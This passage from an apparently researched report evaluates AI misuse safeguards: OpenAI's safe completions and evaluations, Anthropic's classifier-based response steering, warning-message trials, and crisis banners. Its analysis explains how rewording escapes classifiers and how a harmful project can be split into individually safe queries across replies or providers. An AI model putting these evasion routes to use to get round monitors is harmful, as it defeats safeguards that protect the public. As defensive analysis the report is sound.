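The human reviewers judged replies to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written each reply. Their agreement with the automated grader makes it less likely that using one model to grade another distorted the results. But OpenAI recruited the reviewers for their record on general knowledge work. They could recognise an answer that looked like instructions for a crime. An expert in the relevant field might also have noticed that a vague-looking paragraph contained the one fact a novice would lack, or that an alarming one was useless.

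All of these results concern the safety of outputs, since the people who wrote the 9,000 prompts never saw the new replies.

### Partial answers in later models

OpenAI has since made the approach its standard. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI changed the refusal style to safe completion in a September 2025 update to the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no reversal.

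In a worked example from the October 2025 text of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join ISIS. The model should decline to write it, but can explain in broad terms how such pamphlets work, what signs of radicalisation to look for and how educators can respond. An able propagandist could write the pamphlet with or without that outline. With propaganda or spam, a partial answer mostly withholds labour, which the user can supply or get from another model. With a weapon, it may withhold knowledge that the user has no other way to get. The same training method could therefore prevent much more harm when applied to weapons than to propaganda or spam.

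Another pair of examples concerns a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. If a user only asks for its volume, the model should calculate it and add a short safety note. If the user says they are building the bomb and need to know how much explosive to buy, the model should refuse. The formula is in any school geometry book, so the refusal withholds nothing of practical value. OpenAI wants the model to refuse even though the output would be safe, because helping someone who has stated an illicit aim would implicitly endorse it.

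The model should also never decide whether to comply by asking users about their intent. This rules out an obvious middle option, but probably a weak one, since a person planning a crime can lie.

When instructions materially change a reply, the model must not apply them silently in a way that misleads the user, unless the instructions are marked confidential. For example, if a developer has told the model to use only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should tell the user that it can't answer in miles before giving the figure in kilometres. Applied to safety, the same principle would favour telling users when an answer is partial.

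OpenAI's published tests reflect the change in approach, at least in name. OpenAI reported GPT-5.6's results on challenging prompts under the heading "Disallowed Content", and GPT-6 Astra's results on the equivalent tests under "Safe Completions", with a "safe completion rate" as the main measure. The rate measures how often the model's response and actions stay within policy. A flat refusal therefore passes just as a good partial answer does, and a model could score 100% by refusing everything, which is why OpenAI also checks for refusals of harmless requests. Astra did better than its predecessors on both measures, but neither shows how often Astra gives partial answers or how much those answers leave out.

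OpenAI also tests Astra as an agent that can take actions. It grades the model's actions as well as its final message, because a model might send a fraudulent email and then decline to continue. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests of this kind, including fraud and the planning of violent attacks, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Steering a reply while the model is running

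Models learn to give partial answers in training. Anthropic can also produce them during a conversation through response steering, which adds instructions to the system prompt when a classifier flags a violation. Several classifiers run alongside a conversation, each a Claude model prompted or fine-tuned to detect one kind of violation. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the reply altogether.

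A provider can rewrite a steering instruction much faster than it can retrain a model, and steering leaves unflagged users with the full service. But it has the same problem as the firework prompts, because it works only when the classifier recognises the request. A misuser whose wording escapes detection gets an unmodified reply. The rest of the conversation also influences the reply, so the added text makes a cautious reply more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

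Anthropic has published no figures on how well steering works. Steering would be easier to test than most safeguards. For suspected spam, the company could randomly assign flagged conversations to one of two cautious instructions, then count how many users in each group tried again.

Researchers have also tried to steer models more directly. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an earlier method, SafeSteer, which adjusts a model's internal activations as it writes to move the reply towards safe content. *ALTSTEER* takes a more conservative approach, keeping the refusal and shaping the rest of the reply into an explanation with constructive alternatives. This should leak less, because the model doesn't attempt any of the original task, but an honest user with a real need gets less help.

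### What users make of a partial answer

A reply that annoys people may drive honest users away and give misusers a reason to rephrase. *Let Them Down Easy!*, the 480-person study of how people perceive refusals, tested this with role play. The researchers gave each participant a request and a motive for making it, such as asking for classic jokes to compile a coffee-table book or to find material to offend people. Participants each rated eight replies on seven-point scales for satisfaction, frustration and willingness to use the model again.

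The motive made almost no difference to the ratings. Participants liked full compliance best even when they were playing someone malicious, followed by partial compliance, then refusals with reasons and redirections, and finally bare refusals. Those in the malicious role reacted more negatively to being refused than those in the benign role, especially to partial compliance, though it remained the least disliked form of refusal.

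These ratings apply less directly to OpenAI's partial answers than the shared name suggests. The partial replies in *Let Them Down Easy!* left out information without acknowledging it, whereas GPT-5's firework reply opened with an apology and a clear statement of what it wouldn't provide, then offered related help. In the study's terms that is a redirection, which participants liked better than a bare refusal but less than partial compliance. Participants may have liked partial compliance partly because they didn't notice the omissions. Whether a provider may hide such omissions is a separate question of honesty.

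The study also found that nine language models from before GPT-5, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seldom used partial compliance. Six reward models, which developers use to score replies during training, often ranked it below every other kind of refusal. Training on scores like these would steer a model away from partial answers, so OpenAI probably needed its purpose-built reward.

The ratings could mean that partial answers discourage misuse or that they encourage it. A misuser who thinks a vague reply is complete may stop there with nothing useful. Another may take the friendly tone as a sign that asking again will work. Participants had no chance to ask again, so the study can't distinguish the two. All the participants were in the United States, and the researchers couldn't verify that people stayed in their assigned roles.

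### Full answers and hints in a school

Few experiments follow what people do after an assistant withholds an answer. In one, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied school pupils who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). The experiment concerned learning rather than misuse.

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes an experiment in autumn 2023 in which nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions, covering around 15% of the term's mathematics. A control group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor. Knowledge at Wharton explains that GPT Tutor included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

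| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with control | Later test, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (full answers) | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (hints) | 127% more | About the same |

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils given full answers did worse once they had to work alone. Bastani and colleagues attribute this to pupils using the model as a "crutch" during practice. Hints largely removed this harm, but they didn't raise test scores above those of pupils who had practised without any technology.

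The experiment, which used random assignment and a measured outcome, shows that the form of an answer can change what people do later. Schools care most about the test at the end, but a misuser is more like a pupil in the practice session, who has the assistant at hand and needs to get through the task once. In that session, the group with hints did far better than the group with full answers. The teachers' input may explain part of the difference, so hints in general may not be more useful than answers, but the result shows that withholding the final answer need not make a task harder to finish.

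A tutor's hint and a safety-minded partial answer also have opposite aims. The tutor chooses a hint that will lead the pupil to the solution, whereas a safeguard needs to omit the step that the user can't work out. If a partial answer explains the method clearly and leaves out only the last line, the user could work out the rest.

### When harmless pieces add up

A partial answer that omits the right detail still protects against only one request. Suppose a harmful project needs eight pieces of information, and any seven are useless without the eighth. Eight separate replies could each correctly receive a safety score of 1, while a single reply containing all eight pieces would receive 0. Safe-completion training scores each reply against its prompt, and the severity grader in OpenAI's evaluation assessed only the final response in a conversation, so a model could score perfectly on both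 and still supply all eight pieces over several replies.

One defence is to withhold a piece of information that a harmful project can't do without, however the user asks for it. If every route to serious harm requires the same operational detail, a model that never gives that detail can safely answer any number of harmless-looking questions. OpenAI's focus on actionable detail relies on something like this. The defence works less well when the essential piece is an ordinary fact that students and engineers need every day, because the provider then has to refuse many honest people or let the model give out the fact.

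OpenAI's *Model Spec* lets models translate, summarise or reformat sensitive material that the user has supplied, on the grounds that someone who already has the material gains little from a new version of it. But the model must not fill in missing parts or correct instructions intended for harm. This distinction is sensible because a user who has seven of eight pieces gains far more from the last one than its content alone would suggest. However, the model can apply it only if the user has shown it the other seven pieces and it recognises what they are for.

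Another defence is to judge the conversation as a whole. OpenAI built tests for Astra around self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the intent. Astra did substantially better on them than its predecessor. OpenAI also ran these tests with a system that combines safety signals from separate conversations. Its tests against persistent attackers count a defence as successful only if the model avoids unsafe assistance in every attempt. This standard is demanding, but it depends on the worst reply, so a series of individually safe replies would pass even if they were harmful together. Anthropic's summaries of account activity come closer to measuring the total assistance given, because they can reveal patterns that look harmful only in aggregate.

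Assessing a person's questions together raises the problem of dual use again, because honest people collect pieces too. A doctoral student might ask about all eight over a year while writing a thesis, and a classifier that looked for the complete set would flag the student along with the misuser. The provider would also have to keep and analyse a long record of each person's questions, which would give them less privacy. It could still miss someone who put four of the questions to one company's assistant and four to another's, because neither company would see the full set.

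## Do warnings at the moment of use stop people?

A warning is meant to change what a user decides to do next, rather than limit what they can get, as a partial answer does. A provider can show it before, alongside or instead of an answer. Researchers have tested such warnings on websites, on social networks and in browsers, several times with random assignment. The warnings usually stopped some people, but those people seem to have been acting out of curiosity, on impulse or by mistake. It is much less certain that a warning would stop someone who had set out to misuse an AI assistant.

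### Four ways a warning could work

A warning may work by telling people that a rule exists, which should help newcomers most, and only the first time. It may also make people think they are more likely to get caught. According to the theory described by CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's register of evaluated programmes, even normally law-abiding people may offend in the right circumstances, and the internet makes offending feel anonymous and safe. A reminder that the police can trace an internet address weakens that feeling if the user believes it.

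A warning can also interrupt an impulse. Someone who is angry or sexually aroused may do things they would not do after a minute's thought, so a pause could be enough to stop them, whatever the message says. But Smith (2024) points out in *Chatbots and warning messages* that while aroused people make more impulsive decisions, they are also less likely to take in a deterrent message.

Finally, a warning can offer help, which matters mainly to people who want to stop. Real warnings often combine these approaches. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the British child-protection charity that published Smith's paper, builds its warnings around four messages: viewing sexual images of children is a crime, it harms children, it has consequences for viewers and their families, and anonymous help is available.

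### The reThink trial on Pornhub

In February 2021, Pornhub began showing a warning to people in the UK who searched for a term on its banned list. The warning linked the term to sexual images of children and gave details of Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline. In March 2022, a chatbot called reThink appeared alongside the warning. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, built the chatbot with pre-written replies instead of a language model. Users could click buttons or type, and the chatbot told them about the law and the help available. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results through August 2023.

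Pornhub also withheld the search results. The Internet Watch Foundation (2022) quotes the company as saying that banned terms "yield zero results", and the list held more than 28,000 terms. Everyone who saw the chatbot had therefore already received no results. The trial tests what a warning and a chatbot add to a block, so it can't show how many people would heed a warning that let them continue.

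Published counts of how often the trial's chatbot appeared differ. The evaluation's summary gives 2.8 million, while WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos* (2024) reported 4.4 million warnings, half of them with the chatbot, which is 2.2 million. The partners' systems counted differently. The Internet Watch Foundation recorded 2.77 million chatbot sessions, but Aylo, Pornhub's owner, recorded 2.19 million, possibly because its software counted users instead. The 4.4 million total adds Aylo's figure to 2.2 million warnings from before the chatbot's launch. With the Foundation's figure it would be about 5 million, and some early data are missing. These totals don't show how many people were warned, since one person could trigger many warnings, or how many stopped.

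Flagged searches did become rarer. Scanlan and colleagues compared the same month in three successive years:

| Month | What people saw after a flagged search | Flagged searches as a share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Reworded warning, chatbot switched off | 0.088% |

The share was about a fifth lower in the first July with the chatbot. A year later, when the partners had switched the chatbot off for four weeks, it was 9% higher again. The switch-off is the best evidence that the chatbot itself had an effect, because a gradual loss of interest would not have reversed at that point. But this was a single short period, and the partners had changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before. In August 2023, with the chatbot back on, the share did not differ significantly from its level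 in the warning-only phase.

The trial had no randomised control group and no data from before the first warning, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the warning from the effect of finding no results. People who learn that a site blocks a search have a reason to stop making it, with or without a warning. Some may have gone to another site, which the researchers couldn't observe, or tried words that weren't on the list.

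In 82% of the sessions with a warning, there was only one. Smith emphasises that one warning was enough to stop further searches for illegal material in those sessions, but some of the people would have made only one such search anyway, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many. A session was also only a browser's record of a visitor, so anyone who opened a private window started a new one. About 0.26% of the sessions with a warning (5,637) kept triggering warnings with no sign of slowing down.

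Few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot received 1,656 requests for information about Stop It Now, or roughly one for every 1,700 times it appeared. It led to 490 visits to the Stop It Now website, and the helpline identified at least 68 calls and chats, from 46 people, that the trial had probably prompted. Reaching even a few dozen people may justify a message that costs almost nothing to show, and some people may have sought help later without mentioning the chatbot. But too few people responded to the offer to explain a fall of a fifth in searches, so if the trial caused the fall, it did so mostly in some other way.

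The response to the chatbot also weakened over time. In its first 30 days, there was one request for every 1,100 times it appeared, a rate well above the average for the whole trial. Scanlan and colleagues found that the impact dropped most after the first three months, and suspect this was because the same people were seeing the same message again.

The warning also reached people who may have been looking for legal material. Smith describes a married father, called Alex in the paper, who rang the helpline twice. He said he had searched only for adult pornography, but one of his search terms implied a lack of consent. After the warning, fear of the police affected his sleep and eating. Other callers had panicked after a single warning and thought they were on a watch list. So a warning can harm honest users even when it withholds nothing beyond what a block already had.

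### Decoy websites with a control group

Three Australian experiments had a control group, which the reThink trial lacked. They were led by Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law at the University of Tasmania, who also evaluated reThink with several of the same colleagues. The team built a working fitness website for young men and placed advertisements on it for pornography sites that did not exist. When a visitor clicked on one, the software randomly either showed him a warning or took him straight to the fake site's entrance page. There he could leave or click "enter", which brought up a notice about routine maintenance. Visitors did not know they were in an experiment.

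For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers could not advertise illegal material. *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) used "barely legal" pornography, in which adult performers look younger, as a stand-in. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) advertised free access for men who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) used the "barely legal" site again to compare threats with offers of help.

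| Fake site and warnings | Participants | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal", four different messages (2021) | 419 | 73% | 48–62% |
| Image sharing, text or text with animation (2022) | 528 | 60% | 43% with text, 38% with animation |
| "Barely legal", deterrence or help (2024) | 474 | About 75% | 35–47% |

In the first experiment, the most effective messages told visitors that the police may trace their internet address or that the material may be illegal. Messages about harm to viewers or performers were less effective, which fits the idea that fear of detection matters. But in the third experiment, offers of help also reduced entries substantially. An offer of help may frighten people too, since it implies that someone thinks they are doing wrong.

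The interruption itself may have caused part of the warnings' effect. Every warning filled the screen until the visitor clicked something, and no group saw a neutral page that also required a click, so the experiments measured the combined effect of the message and the pause.

The image-sharing experiment also shows how easy it is to exaggerate a warning's effect. Of the 177 people who saw the text version, 79 (45%) left at the warning. But many people in the control group turned back at the entrance page without seeing a warning, and some of the 79 would presumably have done the same. Compared with the control group, the warning reduced attempts to enter by 17 percentage points. A provider that counted everyone who left at the warning as a success would have reported more than twice the true effect. It would be easy to make the same mistake with the 82% figure from Pornhub.

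CrimeSolutions rates these warnings "Effective" based on the first two experiments. That rating is fair for the outcome they measured, one click on one site. The researchers did not follow participants afterwards, so men who turned back may have found similar material elsewhere. The participants had also clicked on an advertisement on a fitness site, which takes less intent than typing a banned term into a search box. Even so, at least a third of those who saw a warning tried to enter.

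### Prompts before posting

In February 2021, Twitter began testing a prompt for people who were about to post something offensive. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, who all worked for Twitter at the time, report the results in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021). If a classifier scored an English-language reply as offensive, a box showed the text again and let the user post, edit or delete it. The prompt targeted people in a "hot state", so the experiment mainly tested interrupting an impulse. Over six weeks, Twitter randomly assigned 219,052 users to receive these prompts or not.

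Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The researchers examined 100 of the revisions and judged 37 to be less offensive than the original, 60 equally offensive and three more offensive. In the equally offensive ones, the writer had often changed nothing of substance or had put asterisks in a swear word. If we count only cancellations and less offensive revisions, the prompt worked on about 17% of the prompted replies.

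Users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group. The prompt appeared at most twice a day, and only about two of the average user's six offensive replies were eligible for it, which helps explain why the overall fall is much smaller than 17%. The 6.4% may also be slightly too high. Twitter counted offensive replies with the same classifier that triggered the prompt, so disguising a swear word could have lowered the count without making the reply kinder.

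The prompts did not reduce the total number of replies, so they seem to have disrupted ordinary conversation very little. They also affected later behaviour. The number of people who wrote five or more offensive replies during the test was 12.9% lower in the prompted group, according to the paper's table, although the figure in its discussion is 20%. Other users' answers to the prompted replies were offensive 2.9% of the time, against 3.1% in the control group. That difference is tiny, but most studies of safeguards don't measure effects on other people.

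People who went on to trigger five or more prompts cancelled their first prompted reply about 11% of the time, as often as people who only ever triggered one. So the prompt could influence even frequent offenders at first, but it worked less well with each repetition for both frequent and occasional offenders.

Reddit has tested advice that appears even earlier, while someone is still writing. Its Post Guidance feature lets a community's volunteer moderators set rules for drafts. r/AskReddit, for example, requires every title to end with a question mark, and a rule can show a message and prevent posting until it does. Like the Pornhub trial, this combines a warning with a block. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) randomly switched the feature on for half of 97,616 users in 33 communities and tracked each user for 28 days.

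Users with guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number that stayed up rose by 5.8%. Reddit's automatic filter removed 35% fewer of their posts, but human moderators removed about as many as before. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that two effects cancelled out: some people gave up on posts that would have broken the rules, while others reworded theirs just enough to pass the automatic checks, leaving moderators to catch them.

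To test this, the researchers looked only at users who had submitted at least one post. Moderators removed 17.7% more posts from those with guidance than from those without. This supports the suspicion, but it is weaker evidence than the main results because the feature had discouraged many people from posting, so the remaining users in the two groups were no longer alike.

The guidance had about the same effect on newcomers and regulars on all 13 outcomes. If it worked mainly by telling people about rules, newcomers should have benefited more. Regulars may forget rules too, or the block may cause most of the effect. Either way, a message about a question-mark rule mostly helps people who want to comply. It also gives people who don't want to comply feedback on what the filter will accept, as any visible safeguard does.

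### Design and habituation in browser warnings

Web browsers have shown warnings to very large numbers of people, which makes them useful for studying design and repetition. A browser may warn that a site distributes malware, that it is built to steal passwords (phishing), or that the browser can't confirm the site's identity (an SSL warning). *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded what Chrome and Firefox users did after more than 25 million warnings. Users continued past 9% to 23% of the malware and phishing warnings, 33% of Firefox's SSL warnings and 70% of Chrome's.

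Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, whereas a harmless fault in a site's settings could trigger an SSL warning. People may have learned from this which warnings to take seriously. But that can't explain the gap between the two browsers' SSL warnings, since both warned of the same kind of problem.

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested whether design explained why Chrome users continued past warnings more often than Firefox users. In August 2013 they showed randomly chosen Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning, and 56.1% continued, compared with 67.9% of those who saw Chrome's own warning. The copy left out Firefox's extra confirmation box. After adding an estimate of the box's effect, they attributed a third to a half of the gap between the browsers to design.

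Adding a drawing of a policeman did not help, and the Australian experiments also found no clear benefit from pictures or animation. Requiring a second step made almost no difference, since 98% of the people who took the first step past the copied warning also took the second. Felt and colleagues suspect that the wording, the layout or the choice of default button made the Firefox version more effective. A provider that wants people to heed a warning should probably work on its wording and default option before adding pictures.

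People heed even a good warning less when they see it often. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found that people followed warnings substantially less over three weeks, though the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. Akhawe and Felt also found that more frequent warnings were associated with less attention. In their data, technically skilled users seemed to ignore warnings more often, although the researchers inferred skill partly from whether someone used a test version of the browser.

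These results probably overstate how well a warning would work against misuse. People have a selfish reason to comply with a browser warning, because it protects them. Those who comply with a misuse warning give up something they want, usually for somebody else's benefit.

### Would a determined misuser stop?

Some misuse of AI closely resembles the behavior these experiments studied. A man who asks an image generator for a sexual picture of a colleague may be acting on impulse and may not know that sharing it could be a crime. The image-sharing experiment in Australia tested much the same decision, so a similar warning would probably deter some of these users. It would probably also deter some people who are angry and want help with an abusive message.

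Someone who has spent a month planning a fraud already knows that it is illegal, won't change his mind because of a pause, and doesn't want a helpline. Only the fear of detection is likely to affect him, and only if he thinks the provider can identify him. AI providers can do this more easily than a website with anonymous visitors, since many of their users sign in and some pay by card. A provider that stores flagged conversations can also truthfully warn that its staff may read them. But the risk of being identified will not worry someone who uses a stolen account or runs an open model at home.

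The cost model can roughly estimate a warning's value. In the first decoy experiment, 48% of people entered after seeing the message about illegality, compared with 73% of those who saw no warning. If harm falls in proportion to attempts, the warning leaves about 66% of it (r = 0.66). Suppose the warning burdens honest users only 5% as much as a refusal would, because nearly all of them click through. With H at 100 and B at 1 as before, showing the warning on a flagged request with a 1% chance of being misuse gives an expected loss of about 0.71, compared with 1.0 for allowing the request and 0.99 for blocking it.

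For moderate harms, a warning that lets people continue can work better than both alternatives, even though most misusers ignore it. The result depends heavily on how determined the misusers are. If they were as determined as the fraudster and only 3% turned back, the expected loss would be about 1.02, and the provider would do slightly better without a warning.

A warning is far from enough for catastrophic harms, where a middle option has to remove almost all of the harm to beat blocking. None of the decoy warnings stopped much more than half of the attempts. A provider could still add a warning to a refusal, as Pornhub did, in the hope that fewer people would try again.

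False positives are also a bigger problem for AI providers than they were for Twitter. Human raters judged 95% of a sample of the replies that would have triggered Twitter's prompt to be toxic. With misuse as rare as in the earlier example, 99 of every 100 warnings from an AI provider would go to honest people. A researcher who gets several mistaken warnings a week will learn to click past them without reading, and may miss the ones that matter. An accusing tone would make this worse. Neutral wording would be kinder to honest users, but might remove the fear of detection that seemed to work best in the first decoy experiment.

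A provider could test whether a warning adds anything to a refusal by adding one to a random half of its refusals, the same kind of comparison that would suit steering. It would also need people to read a sample of later conversations that were not flagged. Otherwise, users who had only switched to more careful wording, like the Twitter users with their asterisks, would appear to have stopped.

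## Do crisis messages and contextual advice help people at risk?

Some users that a chatbot's classifiers flag are a danger mainly to themselves. When someone tells a chatbot that they want to die, the safeguard is there to protect them, and it succeeds only if they get support and are safer afterwards. The provider therefore has to judge it differently from a safeguard against misuse. If a suspected fraudster closes the chat after a warning, the provider may have prevented a fraud. A suicidal user who closes the chat after seeing a helpline number may be calling the helpline or may have given up on getting help, and the provider would see fewer flagged messages either way.

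A novelist who sees a helpline number by mistake loses very little, because the number doesn't block the request, while missing a real crisis could lead to a death. Providers can therefore show crisis messages on much weaker evidence than they would need to refuse a request.

### From detection to a different model

Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) describes a classifier that scans active conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It also flags fiction on these themes and, according to Anthropic's published protocol, conversations in which users want to help someone else in distress. When the classifier flags a conversation, a banner offers the user a chat with a trained person, a phone line or other local services. ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the contacts. According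 to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, ThroughLine also supplies the local helplines that ChatGPT users can reach with one click.

Anthropic also trains Claude, and instructs it in the system prompt, to respond to users at risk with compassion and point them towards helplines, professionals or people they trust. A separate classifier triggers the banner, so the banner can appear even when Claude's reply misses the danger.

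OpenAI may also change which model replies. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company said it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen, because its tests had shown that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. This routing is meant to give the user a more careful model, whereas the fallback on Fable switches to a less capable one. After users noticed the switch and reacted strongly, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that routing applies to one message at a time and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

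### Better answers, by the companies' own measures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), published after the company updated GPT-5, gives the most detailed public figures on how often these conversations happen and how the model handles them.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired responses, real traffic | Fall in undesired responses, clinicians' review |
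|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 42% |

ChatGPT had an estimated 800 million weekly users at the time, according to *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), so 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly because such rare conversations are hard to detect.

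The last two columns have different baselines. For real traffic, OpenAI compared the updated model with the version of GPT-5 released in August, and counted a response as undesired if it did not fully comply with the company's own written guidelines. For the other column, psychiatrists and psychologists from OpenAI's network of clinicians compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o. They reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, so even specialists often disagree about whether a reply is good.

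OpenAI does not give a starting rate for real traffic, so a 65% fall in undesired answers could mean a drop from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. On an automated test of hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of desired answers rose from 77% to 91%, which means undesired answers fell by about 61%. But OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail on them.

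The traffic figures also don't show how much of the improvement came from routing, because OpenAI had retrained the model, expanded access to hotlines, started routing and added break reminders at around the same time.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude models handled long conversations worse than single messages. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk and in 86% of longer scenarios. The figures for Opus 4.1 were 97.2% and 56%, so testing only single messages would have missed most of the difference between the two models. Anthropic also had the models continue real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 recovered in 91% of these and Opus 4.1 in 36%. None of the tests covered the crisis banner, and Anthropic doesn't report how many people contacted anyone after seeing it.

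In May 2026, OpenAI added a way for ChatGPT to carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. For example, someone might mention suicidal thoughts one day and the next day ask a question that would look ordinary without the note. On internal tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. The update as a whole improved them by 50% within long single conversations.

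### What outside testers found

Companies that grade models against their own guidelines may overlook what those guidelines leave out. For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 simulated conversations and listed what a good reply to each should contain. The median of the 25 models tested met 71.4% of these criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4%.

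The models were better at avoiding harm than at giving help. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria on harmless responses, but 70.3% of those on practical resources and 46% of those on calming the situation. In 35.3% of the cases where models recognised a crisis, they missed at least one resource step the clinicians had asked for. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these cases and found that the models still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, so most of the failures were incomplete or generic advice. Longer replies tended to score higher, though a person in crisis may not read a long one.

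A blocked reply may be the worst available response to a user in crisis. One model returned no text in 34.2% of the conversations in which the user's distress was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

All of these tests score replies. A reply that clinicians approve of is probably more helpful than one they reject, but Rein and colleagues don't claim that their scores predict what happens to real people.

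### Whether people use the helplines they see

A helpline banner can help only if the person contacts the service and the contact does some good. There is reasonable evidence that contact helps. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of ways to support suicidal people, reports that suicidal distress fell after the calls in all nine studies of telephone crisis lines it covers. But some callers would have felt better anyway, and *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, shows that few studies have used random assignment to rule this out.

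It is much less certain that showing people a crisis line's number leads them to call it. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) note in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that only a minority of people call a crisis line when a search engine shows them one. Ajmani and colleagues likewise describe search engine referrals as largely ineffective at getting people to use helplines. Many social media platforms show hotlines automatically, but Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that little research has examined whether young people use them.

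Two randomised trials tested whether it helps to answer people's reasons for not calling crisis services. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied Koko, an app where people post about their problems and other users reply. Morris co-founded the company behind it. Classifiers and moderators identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app showed all of them a list of crisis services. It asked a random half how likely they were to use the services, and 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest of that half could then choose from a menu of concerns and read a short reply to each. For example, people who feared that a call would bring the police could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

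In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) tried a similar approach on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. They recruited people who had scored high on a test for suicidal thoughts and were not already likely to call. Half received the usual advice. The others received a message that addressed their own reason for not calling, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help.

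| Trial | Outcome | Usual message | With a reply to the person's concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koko, 652 people who answered a follow-up | Said they had used a crisis service | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Koko, all 1,580 people | The same, counting everyone who didn't answer as a "no" | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Dutch helpline, 772 people who finished | Clicked the link to the helpline | 35.7% | 33.1% |

The Koko result is encouraging but uncertain, because almost 59% of participants never answered the follow-up and the researchers had to rely on what the others said they had done. The Dutch researchers recorded actual clicks and found no significant difference. People who had received the tailored message rated themselves more likely to contact the helpline later, by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody could check whether they did.

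The objections may explain part of the difference. In the Dutch trial, the most common objection was that the person's problems weren't serious enough. Koko's designers had left a similar objection off their menu because they couldn't know whether someone was wrong to feel safe, and they feared that arguing would seem dismissive. A fear of the police is easier to address because it often comes from a factual mistake that two sentences can correct.

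The layout of the Dutch page may have mattered more than its wording. Everyone in the trial had to choose at the end between a button marked "exit" and one marked "helpline", and about a third of each group clicked the helpline link. Fewer than 10% of people who take the ordinary self-test continue to the helpline's contact page. Some of the difference may be because the trial participants had volunteered for a study.

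If Koko's effect is real, one more person reports using a crisis service for every 23 who are offered the extra messages. At ChatGPT's scale, applying that rate to 1.2 million people would mean about 52,000 more people contacting a service in a single week. This is only a rough illustration, since neither trial took place in an AI assistant, but helplines would need more staff to handle an increase of that size. The Dutch helpline receives about 450 requests for help a day.

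Other researchers have tried to help people who may never call anyone. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias and colleagues, 2022) tested three online courses of five to eight minutes each on the social network. Ajmani and colleagues report that the approach reduced self-hate. Because this is a change in the person, it is closer to the aim than a reply that graders rate more highly, but it doesn't show that anyone was safer a month later.

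### When a helpline number feels like dismissal

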